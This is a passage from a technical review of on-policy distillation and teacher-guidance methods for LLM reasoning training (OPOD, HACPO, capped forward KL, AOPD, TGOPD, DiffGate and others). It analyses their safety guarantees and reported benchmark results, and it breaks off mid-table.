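A term can exceed κ only if the teacher gives the token more probability than the student. The cap therefore removes the pull towards the tokens whose probability the teacher would raise most, which is nearly the opposite of what OPOD does. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) and *DualOPSD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) both study this rule.

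### Keeping only positive advantages

Suppose we know the true advantage A(s, a) of every action and raise each action in proportion to its positive part, A⁺ = max(0, A). By the covariance formula from the previous section, a small natural-gradient step of size η on a single choice changes expected reward by η times

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r,\ A^+)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A\,A^+]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(A^+)^2\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

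The first step works because advantages average to zero under the student's own policy, and the second because A⁺ is zero wherever A is negative. For a longer solution, we add up this quantity over the states the student visits, so, to first order, expected reward can't fall.

But the update is also safe without clipping. The same calculation then gives 𝔼[A²], which is also never negative and is usually larger. For the student who splits the product 60% of the time, with advantages of +0.2 and −0.3, the rate of improvement is 0.060 without clipping and 0.024 with it. If the advantages are exact, one-sided clipping only discards useful information.

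### Positive margins can still lower reward

Teacher margins don't measure reward, so keeping only their positive part doesn't give the same guarantee. In the formula above, A times A⁺ can't be negative, but A times a positive margin is negative whenever the teacher favours a bad action.

A rule can raise all tokens with positive margins equally, using an on/off weight, or raise each in proportion to its margin, using a magnitude weight. The table shows the effects of both weights, and of the other rules that use the teacher's probabilities, on the three-answer example. The last column is the change in expected reward per unit of step size.

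| Rule | Weight on excellent | Weight on mediocre | Weight on bad | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin (reverse KL) | +2.48 | −4.32 | +0.67 | −0.228 |
| Clamp with b = 1 | +2.48 | −1.33 | +0.67 | −0.060 |
| Positive margin, on/off | +1 | 0 | +1 | −0.056 |
| Positive margin, magnitude | +2.48 | 0 | +0.67 | +0.015 |
| Forward KL | 12 | 0.013 | 1.95 | +0.180 |
| Forward KL, terms capped at 0.05 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 | +0.001 |

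Both one-sided rules avoid the harmful push on the mediocre answer, but they still make the bad one more likely. The on/off weight lowers reward because it treats the excellent and bad answers alike, and the bad one starts out more likely. The magnitude weight keeps enough of the teacher's stronger preference for the excellent answer that reward rises slightly.

That small gain depends on the teacher. If the teacher gave the excellent answer 50% of the time and the bad one 49%, it would still outscore the student, 0.505 to 0.425, but the magnitude weight would lower reward too, at a rate of 0.010.

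Discarding negative margins can also remove useful signal. For the two openings of 17 × 23, the teacher prefers splitting, the better method, to column multiplication. The full margin raises reward at a rate of 0.215, but its positive part raises it at only 0.049, because most of the useful signal was in the negative margin on column multiplication.

OPOD appears to use the on/off weight. Zhao and colleagues add the positive margin directly to the training loss, and the derivative of log π_teacher − log π_student with respect to the student's parameters doesn't depend on the size of the margin. A token that is slightly more likely under the teacher than under the student therefore gets the same weight as one that is a hundred times more likely. OPOD would use the magnitude weight if it treated the positive margin as an advantage, as ordinary on-policy distillation does with the full margin.

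### Clipping at zero keeps lucky errors

Since true advantages make one-sided updates safe, a developer might estimate them and keep the positive estimates. This introduces a bias. Suppose an action has a true advantage of zero and its estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The estimates average zero, but their positive parts average

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\sigma Z)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

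where Z is a standard normal variable. Clipping removes the unlucky errors that would have cancelled the lucky ones. These errors can be far larger than the real effects. If the student succeeds half the time and we judge an action by a single pass-or-fail attempt, its apparent gain after clipping averages 0.25, whereas the average teacher advantages that Armandpour and colleagues measured were around 0.01 or less.

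The bias would do little harm if it were the same for every action, because an equal increase disappears when the probabilities are renormalised. In practice, rare actions have noisier estimates, so clipping favours them. Suppose a student chooses evenly between two actions. The good one has a true advantage of +0.05 and a standard error of 0.02, while the bad one has a true advantage of −0.05 and a standard error of 0.30.

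| Weight | Average for the good action | Average for the bad action | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, unclipped | +0.050 | −0.050 | +0.0025 |
| Estimate, clipped at zero | 0.050 | 0.096 | −0.0012 |
| Estimate minus two standard errors, clipped at zero | 0.014 | 0.002 | +0.0003 |

Clipping at zero gives the bad action nearly twice the push of the good one, so an update that would help on average does harm instead. Clipping makes the estimate too optimistic because it discards negative signals about an action, even though discarding them looks cautious.

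The method in the last row fixes this by subtracting a margin for error *before* clipping. For an action with no true advantage, the average apparent gain falls from 0.4σ to less than 0.01σ. The average improvement is much smaller than with the unclipped estimate, but the developer gets a guarantee for the current update, not just for the average over many updates.

To see why, let L(s, a) be a lower confidence bound on each advantage, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold at once. Define the new policy by

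$$\pi'(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta w(s,a)},\qquad w(s,a)=\max\big(0,\,L(s,a)\big)$$

Its average advantage in state s, measured under the old policy, is

$$\frac{1}{Z(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\big(e^{\eta w(s,a)}-1\big)\,A(s,a)$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting 1 inside the bracket changes nothing, because the old policy's advantages average to zero. The bracket is zero unless L is positive, and if L is positive and the bound holds, A is positive too. No term in the sum can then be negative. By the performance difference lemma,

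$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ J(\pi)\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta$$

This is safe policy improvement with no slack, and it holds for any step size. Where the developer has no data, L is negative and the student keeps its old behaviour, much as SPIBB and DPRL copy the baseline in states with too few samples. If π is the original baseline, the guarantee is relative to that baseline. If there are several updates, the developer has to divide δ among them.

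The proof assumes that the student can change each action's probability in each state separately. A neural network shares parameters between states, so raising a token's probability in one context may change it in others.

The bounds also require many attempts to estimate. Near a success rate of 50%, it takes 400 attempts to measure how often the student succeeds after one token with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. This is practical for a few important decisions but not for every token in a solution. Existing one-sided methods omit this measurement, and OPOD doesn't estimate the advantage of individual tokens at all.

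### OPOD's results

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen3-Omni-30B, a model that handles text, images and audio. They trained a separate copy with GRPO on each kind of data, then used the three specialists as teachers for a fresh copy, sending each prompt to the teacher for its type of input.

| Model | Average of 12 tests | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.0 | 85.8 |
| GRPO on all the data together | 67.3 | 86.2 |
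| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Text teacher, the best on average | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| OPOD without one-sided guidance | 69.0 | 87.2 |
| OPOD | 70.8 | 87.6 |

Ordinary distillation raised the average but cut the score on ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, by more than 12 points. The image teacher scored 87.8 on that test, so the student got worse by imitating a better teacher. OPOD ended above the starting model on all 12 tests, but a smaller version with 7 billion parameters fell from 31.8 to 31.1 on the science test GPQA.

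One-sided guidance doesn't seem to be what protected ChartQA, because OPOD without it still scored 87.2. OPOD has several other safeguards that ordinary distillation lacks:

- It trains on the task's own rewards at the same time.
- It adds a reward when the teacher finds a correct final answer likely, or when the student's reasoning makes the correct answer more likely to the teacher.
- It adjusts the strength of each teacher separately. The weights started near 0.6 and fell to the minimum of 0.1 after 24 updates for audio, 54 for text and 80 for images.

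Removing one-sided guidance lowered the average by 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for removing the separate teacher weights and 2.0 for removing the extra reward. Zhao and colleagues ran each setting only once, and nearly two thirds of the 1.8-point drop came from GPQA and two mathematics competitions with few questions, so the benefit of one-sidedness is uncertain.

It's also unclear what the ablation compares. If the experimenters removed only the max and still differentiated the margin directly, the teacher's guidance would have had no average effect on the student, because the gradients of a policy's log-probabilities average to zero over its own samples. The ablation would then compare one-sided guidance with no token-level guidance, rather than with two-sided guidance.

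### HACPO's results

Zhang and colleagues' clearest example of harm from sharing involves Qwen3-4B and an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.635 | 0.789 |
| Naive sharing | 0.583 | 0.691 |
| HACPO | 0.755 | 0.818 |

With other pairs, naive sharing often improved a model, but less than training alone did. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 0.412 to 0.526 when it shared answers with a Llama model, but it reached 0.578 by itself and 0.597 with HACPO. In training repeated with five random seeds for one pair, HACPO scored 2.8 and 2.9 percentage points higher on a standard mathematics test than separate training with twice the usual number of attempts, so that improvement is unlikely to be luck.

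When Zhang and colleagues removed clipping from HACPO while training a 4B and an 8B model together, training became very unstable. HACPO raises the lower limit slightly with each update on the same batch of answers, typically from 0.80 to 0.825 after one update. Results were worse when they kept the limit fixed.

However, this ablation provides little evidence about the one-sided cap at 1. When a 1.7B model learned from a 4B model's answers, the ratio averaged about 0.90, with per-step averages between 0.86 and 0.94. Ratios above 1 are rare, so the lower limit probably accounts for most of clipping's effect. HACPO also gives less weight to unfamiliar answers within the permitted range. Its usual setting squares the ratio, so an answer with a ratio of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81.

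HACPO's theorems are about how it calculates advantages, not its clipping. From each answer's reward, it subtracts an average reward that includes the other models' answers, rescaled for how good each model is. If the learner succeeds 80% of the time and its partner 40%, the partner's rewards count double. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average is correct over all prompts if the true success rates are known, and they bound the error from estimating those rates on one batch.

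With two models, 128 prompts, eight answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of 0.19 in each success rate. Two models that each succeed 60% of the time could appear to differ by almost a factor of two. HACPO averages over several batches, which should reduce this error. But neither theorem covers the clipping or shows that an update raises expected return, so the evidence for HACPO's safety is purely experimental.

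### Clamping both sides

He and colleagues used the two-sided clamp as a control experiment, to see whether it could prevent sudden instability late in training. They distilled a 1.5B model with long solutions and measured the largest gradient after the first 50 updates:

| Signal | Peak gradient, 15,000 tokens | Accuracy | Peak gradient, 18,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 14.3 | 54.5% | 12.4 | 54.6% |
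| Clamped to ±5 | 12.5 | 55.3% | 11.3 | 53.7% |
| Clamped to ±1 | 0.95 | 55.1% | 0.96 | 53.5% |

The tight clamp removed the spikes but made no consistent difference to accuracy, as the three-answer example suggests. A clamp makes bad updates smaller but doesn't distinguish them from good ones.

DTDD's more elaborate main method looks for a stretch of text where student and teacher disagree strongly, discards the student's solution from there on, and trains the student on the teacher's continuation. In the same long-solution experiments, this reduced the peak gradients to 1.4 and 1.8, so the simple clamp was at least as good at preventing spikes.

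The takeover also let an untrained 1.7B base model reach 21.3% on competition mathematics after about 70 updates instead of 180, although both methods finished near 22%. On ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, it raised the best success rate from 76.5% to 81.3%. He et al. found that takeovers tended to help when the teacher was much better than the distilled student. In an online-shopping task where the teacher was worse than the student, they steered training towards a poor example.

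### Evidence that negative signals matter

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* tested constant margins and found that −0.5 improved the student while +0.2 ruined it. This suggests that the teacher's negative signals produce much of the improvement in ordinary distillation, whereas one-sided guidance assumes that a student can do without them.

Those experiments trained only on the 20% of tokens the student had considered least likely. The remaining tokens hardly matter, because the student is nearly certain of them and the teacher usually agrees. More than half of all tokens had an absolute margin below 0.0001. Pushing down the unlikely tokens makes the student favor its preferred choices more strongly, and this alone matched ordinary distillation from a 4B teacher. A version that pushed harder where the student was more uncertain reached 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 35.1%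 for distillation.

Some of this improvement probably comes from ability the student already had. The student was Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode switched off, and its solutions grew to about 12,000 tokens during training. On the same test, Chen and colleagues measured 11.9% for the untrained model with that mode off, while Hossain and colleagues reported a starting score of 51.5% for the model. Suppressing unlikely tokens may mainly have brought back longer reasoning, and might do much less for a model that already reasons at length.

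The same paper compares the margin on the final-answer tokens with the verifier's judgement, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 500 questions. With the 4B teacher, 40.8% of incorrect answers had positive margins and 20.4% of correct ones had negative margins. If we keep only the positive margins, at least a third of the remaining answers are wrong.

A larger teacher made this worse. With a 235B teacher, 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of incorrect ones had negative margins, so the teacher assigned low probability to nearly everything the student wrote. About 60% of the few answers with positive margins were wrong.

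OPOD's good results are consistent with this evidence because, although OPOD ignores the teacher's negative margins, its reward term still lowers the probability of solutions that score below their group's average. A purely one-sided method without such a reward term would make bad tokens less likely only through rescaling, so bad habits that the teacher never corrects directly may survive.

### Capping the terms of forward KL

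The capped forward KL in OPSD keeps the teacher's negative signals and loses most of the positive ones. Hossain and colleagues prove exactly what happens to a capped token. Let U be the set of tokens whose terms are below the cap. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token j (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) is

$$p_j\sum_{a\in U}q_a\;-\;q_j\,\mathbf 1[j\in U]$$

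where the last factor is 1 if j is in U and 0 otherwise. For an uncapped token, the second term pulls the logit up towards the teacher. For a capped token this term disappears and only the first remains. It is positive if U contains any token the teacher might choose, so gradient descent *lowers* the logit of a token that the teacher wanted to raise.

The token's probability doesn't have to fall, because the other logits change too. Hossain and colleagues give an example with three tokens and κ = 0.05:

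| Token | Student | Teacher | Change in probability without the cap | Change with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.168 | −0.014 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.049 | +0.012 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.119 | +0.002 |

We calculated the changes from the formula, per unit of a small gradient step. The teacher strongly prefers token 3, but with the cap, most of the probability that token 1 loses goes to token 2, on which the teacher and student already agree. In the three-answer example, the cap removes the pull towards both the excellent and the bad answer. Only a faint pull towards the mediocre answer remains, and the rate of improvement drops from 0.180 to less than 0.001.

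OPSD uses the cap because a teacher with a reference solution in its prompt often writes in a different style, and differences over headings or line breaks can dominate the loss. But the cap removes much more than style. Hossain and colleagues found that κ = 0.05 eliminated 97% of the positive part of the KL on correct solutions and 94% on failed ones. Chen and colleagues measured about 56%, but with a much lower cap and a different set-up, so the results aren't directly comparable.

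The effect may also reinforce itself. As capped tokens lose influence, the student can drift further from the teacher, which pushes more terms over the cap. The share of tokens with at least one capped term rose from 31% to 44% over 100 updates of a 1.7B model. Hossain and colleagues offer this feedback as a possible explanation for the drift but do not prove it.

The best experimental evidence comes from DualOPSD, in which the teacher learns as well. After each student update, Chen and colleagues train the teacher towards the updated student, while preserving the effect of the reference solution on the teacher's predictions. This second update also minimises forward KL, so the same proposition applies to it. They tried capping its large positive terms, limiting its large negative terms, and leaving it alone. The scores are the students' averages on three mathematics competitions, over three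 training runs:

| Student | Before training | Positive terms capped | Negative terms limited | No clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1% | 7.6% | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 22.2% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 23.7% | 42.6% | 42.4% |

Capping the positive terms lowered scores by about 12 percentage points on average and left the smallest student below its starting score. Limiting the negative terms lowered scores by less than 3 points. These results fit the proposition well, but they concern the teacher's update. The student's own loss was capped in every version, and Hossain and colleagues also kept the cap in all their experiments, so neither study measures what the student would gain without it.

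Hossain and colleagues suggest raising κ or capping the total divergence at each position instead of its individual terms. Capping the total would remove the teacher's signal at positions over the limit and leave it unchanged elsewhere, so it could not reverse the direction of a single token's update. It still would not distinguish a difference in style from a useful correction.

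## Accepting the teacher only where outcomes support it

Teacher margins contain no information about outcomes, however they are clipped, but a verifier can supply that information. Some methods in this section use the verifier to check whether a suggestion helps the student, others check whether the teacher can solve the problem, and others check only whether the student has failed.

### Weighting the teacher's actions by advantage

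Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD), the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, starts from forward-KL distillation and multiplies each of the teacher's actions by its advantage for the student. It maximises

$$J_{\text{AOPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim S}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\big[A^S(s_t,a)\,\log S_\theta(a\mid s_t)\big]\Big]$$

where T is the teacher, S is a frozen copy of the student that writes the solutions, and S_θ is the student in training. Without the factor A^S, this would be ordinary forward-KL distillation. With it, the student moves away from the opening 20² − 3², whose advantage for the student is −0.40, and the more the teacher favours that opening, the harder the push against it.

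Measuring each advantage directly would mean restarting the student after every action the teacher might take. AOPD avoids this by using the student's ordinary attempts and their final rewards. For an attempt with reward R, the estimate is

$$\frac{R-b}{H}\sum_t\Big[w_t\log S_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_a T(a\mid s_t)\log S_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad w_t=\frac{T(a_t\mid s_t)}{S(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where b is the average reward of the student's other attempts at the same prompt. The importance ratio w_t makes the first term average to the value of the teacher's actions, and the second term subtracts the student's own average value.

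We can check this on the two openings of 17 × 23. The student splits the product 60% of the time and the teacher 90% of the time, and b is 0.70. Each kind of attempt then puts these weights on the log-probabilities of the openings:

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Weight on splitting | Weight on column multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits, right answer | 54% | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| Splits, wrong answer | 6% | −0.42 | +0.07 |
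| Column, right answer | 16% | −0.27 | +0.045 |
| Column, wrong answer | 24% | +0.63 | −0.105 |
| **Average** | | **+0.18** | **−0.03** |

The averages equal the teacher's probability times the advantage, 0.9 × 0.2 and 0.1 × (−0.3), so the estimate is right on average. But 22% of individual attempts push splitting down, even though it is the better method.

The ratio w_t can be very large when a token is likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. AOPD therefore caps the ratio at c = 4 and applies the same cap in the second term, replacing T(a | s) with the smaller of T(a | s) and 4S(a | s). Without the cap, training fluctuated much more.

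### Why an exact small step is safe

Sabbaghi and colleagues consider the best update under a limit on how far the student may move, as they did for ordinary distillation. For AOPD the new policy is

$$S^+(a\mid s)=\frac{S(a\mid s)+\eta\,T(a\mid s)\,A^S(s,a)}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}[A^S(s,a)]}$$

To find its average advantage, multiply by A^S and add up over the actions. The first term vanishes because the student's advantages average to zero under its own policy. The second term already contains one factor of A^S, so it becomes a square:

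$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S^+}\big[A^S(s,a)\big]=\frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\big[A^S(s,a)^2\big]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\big[A^S(s,a)\big]}\ \ge\ 0$$

The performance difference lemma implies that expected reward can't fall. The theorem is about the average over prompts, but the inequality holds in every state the student can reach, so the same proof shows that expected reward can't fall on any individual prompt.

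In the three-answer example, a step of η = 0.1 raises expected reward from 0.425 to 0.451, while forward-KL distillation with the same η raises it to 0.441. With the cap, the step raises expected reward only to 0.439, because the teacher favours the excellent answer by a factor of 12 and the cap limits that factor to 4.

In the two-route problem, forward-KL distillation lowers expected reward at first, while AOPD with η = 0.1 raises it from 0.46 to 0.50. The drawback of this safety is that AOPD also cuts the student's use of the hard route from 10% to 7%, so the student gets less practice on the route that gives the teacher its advantage.

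The proof works for any non-negative weights in place of T, so the guarantee would hold even with a random teacher. The guarantee comes from the advantages, and the teacher only determines which actions get the largest updates. If the teacher is identical to the student, AOPD becomes ordinary policy-gradient learning and can still improve the student, whereas distillation would leave the student unchanged.

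### Which assumptions fail in training

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- *Exact advantages.* This fails. The experimenters used four attempts per prompt. At a success rate of 70%, R − b then has a standard deviation of about 0.53, which dwarfs the single-token advantages that Armandpour and colleagues measured. Averaging over many attempts helps, but a single update can still go the wrong way.
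- *Full support.* The student must give some probability to everything the teacher might do. A language model does this formally, and Sabbaghi and colleagues switched off the sampling filters that would remove unlikely tokens. In practice, a token with a probability of one in a million never turns up in the student's attempts, so nobody learns its advantage.
- *A step in policy space.* The student must be able to adjust each state separately, which a neural network can't do.
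- *A small step.* With the cap, η must be below 1/c, or 0.25, so that no probability becomes negative. But η isn't the optimiser's learning rate, and the training procedure never measures or enforces it.

Two of the four conditions fail at every update, so the case for AOPD's safety in practice depends on its test scores. If all four held at every update, the guarantee would ensure that no update made the student worse, so the final student, after 450 updates, would be no worse than the original.

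### AOPD's results

These scores compare AOPD with GRPO and with forward-KL distillation from the same teacher. "Itself" means the teacher was the student with extra information, such as a correct solution, in its prompt.

| Student | Teacher | Test | Start | GRPO | Distillation | AOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Larger model | Held-out mathematics | 56.6 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
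| Qwen3-1.7B | Larger model | AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 22.3 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Larger model | MultiPL-E | 31.4 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | AIME 2024 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Itself | MultiPL-E | 55.9 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Itself | Biology | 20.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Itself | Biology | 36.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

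AOPD ended above the starting model in 27 of the 28 comparisons that Sabbaghi and colleagues report. The exception, in the last row, is a 50-question biology test, where the model's score fell from 36.0 to 32.0 with AOPD but rose to 44.0 with ordinary distillation. The drop is only two questions and could easily be chance. On a second biology test, AOPD raised the same model's score slightly, from 84.5 to 84.8. The drop on the first test doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't cover real training, but it does mean that a developer who uses AOPD isn't guaranteed a better model.

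The gains over GRPO are stronger evidence that the teacher helps. Both methods use the same verifier, so the teacher must be adding something, at least in mathematics. The advantage is less consistent on the programming tests.

### Three attempts by the teacher

A simpler idea is to test the teacher on each prompt before learning from it. *Verify Before You Distill* does this with Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation (TGOPD). The teacher writes three solutions to each prompt, and a verifier checks them. If at least two pass, the student trains on the teacher's margins for that prompt. Otherwise, it learns only from the verifier, using a version of GRPO.

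If the teacher solves a prompt with probability R, the chance that the gate admits it is the chance of two or three passes:

$$3R^2(1-R)+R^3=3R^2-2R^3$$

| Teacher's success rate | Chance of admission |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

The student's success rate doesn't appear in the formula. If the student already solves a prompt 90% of the time, a teacher that solves it 70% of the time passes the gate in 78% of cases, and distillation then pulls the student towards a worse policy. A teacher that solves a prompt 40% of the time would greatly help a student that solves it 5% of the time, but the gate rejects that teacher in 65% of cases.

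An alternative is to admit the teacher only if its pass rate beats the student's. The verifier already scores four student attempts per prompt, so this comparison requires no extra scoring. With a 70% teacher and a 90% student, the chance of admission drops from 78% under the two-of-three rule to about 14%. But so few attempts make the comparison noisy. If the success rates were reversed, it would admit the better teacher only 64% of the time, compared with 97% under the two-of-three rule.

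Even a perfect comparison would measure only how well the teacher does by itself, so the squares teacher would still pass, although the student can't follow up its opening.

### Confidence is a poor substitute for checking

Running the teacher three times would be unnecessary if its confidence already showed when it was right. To test this, the experimenters collected ten teacher solutions for each of 2,400 code prompts and 2,400 mathematics prompts. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated prompts with a pass rate of at least 70% from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt from the first group has a higher confidence than a random prompt from the second, so random guessing gives 0.50. Confidence scored 0.73 on mathematics but 0.51 on code, where it was practically useless.

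On prompts that the teacher solved less than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong in 84% of cases for code and 61% for mathematics. The mathematics figure is less striking than it looks, because most of the teacher's answers to those prompts were wrong anyway.

### TGOPD's results

The specialist teachers were copies of the starting model trained with GRPO. The students then trained on one domain at a time, or on mathematics, code and instruction following together.

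| Student and test | Start | Ordinary distillation | TGOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one domain at a time, average of seven tests | 45.9 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| 35B, one domain at a time, average of seven tests | 58.7 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| 35B, code only, LiveCodeBench | 60.0 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 35B, all domains together, LiveCodeBench | 60.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| 35B, all domains together, HMMT mathematics | 64.3 | 60.7 | 62.4 |

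The gate usually improved on ordinary distillation, and on LiveCodeBench the code-only student beat its teacher, which scored 62.7. But in the last two rows, a gated student ended below its starting model. Checking each prompt doesn't prevent training on one domain from damaging performance on another.

A stricter gate isn't always safer. In a separate experiment with five teacher attempts, requiring three to pass worked best. Requiring all five to pass lowered the HMMT score to 52.0, below the 54.3 of ordinary distillation, presumably because the gate rejected too much good guidance.

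Most of the benefit may come from leaving out bad guidance. Students that skipped rejected prompts, instead of training on them with GRPO, still beat ordinary distillation on average in all four settings. For the 4B student trained on all domains, skipping these prompts scored higher than using GRPO on them, at 55.0 against 54.5.

The three attempts add little training time because they run on the teacher's processors, which would otherwise be idle while the student generates text. In one run, utilization of those processors rose from 9.8% to 78.9%, and in a matched comparison each training step took 5.9% longer.

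### Guidance only after failure

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, look at the student's result instead. Their method adds this term to the GRPO advantage of each token:

$$\lambda\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\,(1-R)\cdot 2\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_t}{2}\Big)$$

Here R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, p is the student's success rate on that prompt, m_t is the teacher margin, and λ and γ are settings. The teacher therefore affects only wrong solutions, and its influence shrinks as the student succeeds more often on the prompt. The last factor keeps each margin between −2 and 2. With γ = 1, the teacher's weight is λ if every attempt fails and λ/4 if three quarters succeed.

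This fits the finding that teachers help more when the student is on its way to a wrong answer. It also provides a learning signal on prompts where every attempt fails, from which GRPO alone learns nothing. But nobody checks whether the teacher can solve those prompts, and its influence is greatest on the hardest ones, where it is also most likely to fail.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that disagreement between student and teacher doesn't reliably show which solutions are wrong. Average disagreement predicted whether a solution was right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.50 and 0.49 on mathematics and 0.60 on code, where 0.50 is chance.

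With two small Qwen3 students, DiffGate raised average accuracy on code by 1.7 and 1.8 points over GRPO. On mathematics, average accuracy stayed within half a point of GRPO's, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.1 and 3.9 points. The paper's theory shows that the teacher's signal stays bounded, but it doesn't show that reward improves.

### Learned gates

Testing every step with fresh attempts takes a lot of compute, so one could train a model to predict the results instead. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about photographed rooms, such as which of two objects is closer. Its gate chooses among reasoning steps that the answering model itself proposes while answering, without changing that model's parameters.

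Suppose a gate could use the true action value of every step to keep only steps at or above some threshold. Removing the lowest values from a distribution can't lower its average, so the gated policy is no worse than the original, as long as at least one step passes. For the two openings of 17 × 23, a threshold of 0.7 removes column multiplication and raises the success rate from 70% to 90%.

If a teacher proposes the steps, an arbitrary threshold is no longer safe. A threshold of 0.5 would accept a teacher's opening after which the student succeeds 55% of the time, even though the student averages 70% without it. The threshold would have to be at least the student's own value in that state.

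A real gate learns from m sampled completions of each step. For answers with at most K steps, Lin and colleagues state that

$$J(\pi_\phi)-J(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \Delta^*-\delta_1K\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2m}}-\delta_2K\,\epsilon_{\text{gate}}$$

The symbols are:

- π_0 is the original policy and π_φ the policy with the learned gate.
- Δ* is the gain from a perfect gate.
- η is the failure probability for one value estimate, not a step size.
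- ε_gate is how often the learned gate disagrees with the sampled results.
- δ_1 and δ_2 are constants that depend on the problem.

The bound has a sensible form, but Lin and colleagues give neither a full derivation nor values for the constants. It also requires the gate to keep a minimum share of steps in every state, and true values not to be too close to the threshold. With K = 6, η = 0.05 and δ_1 = 1, a hundred completions per step would still allow a loss of 0.81 from sampling error alone. Reducing that loss to 0.01 would take about 660,000 completions per step.

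The gate they used instead ranks 20 candidates and picks the best, even if none is good. Its training labels also include a bonus for steps whose outcomes vary widely, which is the opposite of pessimism.

It still worked well on average. On the ScanNet dataset, GPT-5.4 rose from 34.1 to 44.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.1 to 49.0, and both improved on three other datasets. But individual skills could get worse. On one of those datasets, GPT-5.4's score for counting objects fell from 24.2 to 14.8.

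### A proposed condition for when guidance helps

In *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for when guidance helps. They mix two estimates of the GRPO gradient, one from ordinary attempts and one from attempts with guidance in the prompt, weighting the guided estimate by λ. Guided attempts add information but come from a different distribution, so they introduce bias.

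Let σ² be the variance of the ordinary estimate, δ the total variation distance between guided and ordinary attempts, T the number of tokens and R_max the largest reward. Writing B = R²_max δ²T, their bound on the mean squared error is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2+\lambda^2(\sigma^2+2B)$$

They conclude that guidance helps when B is much smaller than σ², and that the best weight is σ²/(σ² + B). So guidance should help most when it changes the student's behaviour only slightly and the ordinary gradient is noisy.

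The algebra doesn't support this conclusion. Minimising the bound gives half the stated weight, σ²/(2σ² + 2B), and an error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+2B}{\sigma^2+B}$$

That is never below σ²/2, which is what a developer would get from the same number of extra attempts without guidance. The bound therefore shows a benefit from more data but not from guidance. Torres and colleagues also predict that guidance becomes harmful late in training, but they use T inconsistently to get this result. They derive the bias with T as the number of tokens, then use T as the number of training steps.

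A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't account for whether guidance leads to correct answers. The paper defines a measure of this but doesn't use it to calculate the optimal weight. Yet the best reason to use guidance is that it can produce a correct answer when all of the student's own attempts fail.

The method averaged 60.8 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for GRPO. I give this result little weight because a table of the computing time needed to reach 50% on AIME 2024 lists final scores between 27.3% and 36.7%, all below that threshold.

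### Training a model to override bad guidance

In all these methods, something other than the student decides what to accept from the teacher. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Thinking Outside the Box* whether a model can learn to make that decision itself. They gave three frontier models step-by-step plans for four kinds of task, some useful and some plausible but misleading. Useful plans raised the score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task, while misleading plans lowered it in all 12, by between 2.3 and 43.3 points.

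They then trained two smaller models using only misleading plans. In the supervised stage, each model saw a misleading plan and learned to produce a correct solution anyway. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it received a reward for succeeding despite the plan.

| Model and training | No plan | Useful plan | Misleading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, before | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
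| After supervised training | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| After both stages | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, before | 25.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 |
| After supervised training | 30.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| After both stages | 32.0 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

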